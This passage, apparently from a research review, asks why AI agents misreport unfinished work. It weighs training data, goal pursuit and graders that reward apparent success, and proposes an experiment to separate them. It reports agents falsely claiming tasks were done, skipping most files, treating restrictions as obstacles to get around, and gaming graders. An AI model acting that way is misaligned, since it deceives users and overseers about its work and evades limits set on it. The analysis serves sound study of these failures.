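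The closest evidence on base models suggests that human text is not why agents often fail to admit failure. In the hedging study described earlier, older base models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, and preference training reversed this. But hedging is only loosely related to reporting unfinished work, so the most useful missing experiment is the blocked-task test with base models.

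#### Filtered assistant data

The filtering explanation better fits the differences between models, because companies choose their own examples. It also fits the fact that some improvements are narrow. Guo and colleagues found that OpenAI had specifically trained GPT-5 to be less deceptive, which they think explains its good results on downloads. But GPT-5 still hid most failures when a file-reading tool was broken, a situation no more complicated than a missing web page.

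OpenAI responded to false claims by an earlier model, o3, by training GPT-5 on infeasible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure, according to the overclaiming study. The later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews, although those reviews were feasible. Training of this kind may teach a model to say that a task is impossible without teaching it to admit that it skipped part of a feasible one.

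This agrees with the experiments on declining, in which a few thousand examples restored abstention, but the effect did not always carry over to different situations. It does not show that missing examples were the original cause. OpenAI changed the rewards along with the tasks, and nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-5.6 received the same training as GPT-5.

The planner experiment offers some indirect support. Assistant data contains many examples of a model declining at the outset, but far fewer of an agent with tools deciding not to use them. A planner's job is closer to the first case, because it only has to judge what a task needs, not complete it. That would explain why Qwen3.5-122B was so much better at stopping as a planner than as an agent. A simpler possible explanation is that planning forces any model to check its list of tools.

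#### Goal pursuit

OpenAI's long-running model is this section's best evidence for goal pursuit. Training for long tasks made it more persistent, and it treated a restriction as something to get past, as the essay on "wanting" predicted. OpenAI describes the remaining problem as a tendency to take unwanted actions in pursuit of the user's goal.

Agents that skip work fit this explanation much less well. A system with a strong tendency to complete reviews would open all the files, especially when nothing blocked it, rather than open 11 out of 80 or quit after seeing a list of 258 errors.

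Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this kind of slackness directly. They asked eight models to do simple building tasks with blocks, and tested separately how well each model could do the parts of the task, such as measuring a block. From those tests they estimated the score that a model would get if it used its abilities fully. Its goal-directedness is then

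(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

Suppose random choices produce a 14 cm tower, and a model able to build an 18 cm tower builds a 17 cm one. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 14)/(18 − 14), or 0.75. A weak model can score 1 if it builds the tallest tower it can, so the measure separates effort from skill.

Most of the models scored below 1. They often measured the blocks too few times when measuring was one step in a larger task, although they measured well when that was the whole task. Prompts encouraging them to try harder helped only somewhat. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, before the heaviest reinforcement learning on long tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how single-minded current agents are. But it shows that language models can be useful agents without being fully committed to their tasks.

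Goal pursuit could explain skipped work if the agent's goal were something other than finishing the task, such as getting a favorable grade. Such an agent would work around restrictions when that helped and skip work when nobody would notice. Redwood Research described this possibility, which would be very hard to distinguish in these tests from a habit that rewards had produced.

#### Reward for apparent success

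Rewards can explain both kinds of bad behavior. Suppose that an agent which does all the work passes the grader with probability *s*, and one which skips most of it and claims to be done passes with probability *p*. Doing the work also has a cost *c*, such as a penalty for long outputs or the risk of running out of steps. Skipping the work then pays when

*p* > *s* − *c*.

On a short task, *c* is close to zero and an honest attempt is nearly always the better choice. On a long, tedious task, *c* grows, but a false claim takes no more effort than before. If *s* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.5, the agent does better by skipping the work once *c* exceeds 0.4. If the obstacle is a restriction rather than tedium, *s* may be near zero without a workaround, so either a workaround or a false claim can do better than an honest attempt within the restriction.

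Several results agree with this. Agents overclaimed on large collections of files but not reliably on simple ones. A promise of partial credit made the small coding model work harder. Complaints of laziness followed an attempt to make Claude more concise, and Nolan quotes an applied scientist at Amazon who thinks that pressure to keep answers short, and therefore cheap, leads models to do less than users ask. Model judges also rate confident false reports above honest reports of failure, so *p* would be high if developers used such judges in training. OpenAI, which trained o3, attributes the model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

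The explanation's weakness is that it can fit almost any result. One can attribute frequent cheating to careless graders and rare cheating to strict ones, and outsiders cannot check because companies do not publish their graders. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating might come from better grading, more examples of good conduct, or both.

The overclaiming study suggests another way that rewards could produce false reports. Perhaps the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported. A model that learned to do the work would then have earned the same rewards as one that learned only to produce a convincing report, because no task separated the two. The difference would appear only later, on a task too long or difficult to finish. On this account, training lacked graded tasks that would reveal the difference, and adding more human stories about giving up would not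 supply them.

A developer could separate the effects of data and reward by training four copies of one base model. Two would see examples of agents that stop and report an obstacle, and two would see only successful runs. In each pair, one copy's grader would check only whether the task was completed, and the other's would also check the final report against the record. If the examples made no lasting difference under the completion-only grader, that would show that rewards can produce these false reports whatever the data contains. If the copy trained only on successful runs still made false reports under the stricter grader, the shortage of examples would be an obstacle to learning honest reporting.
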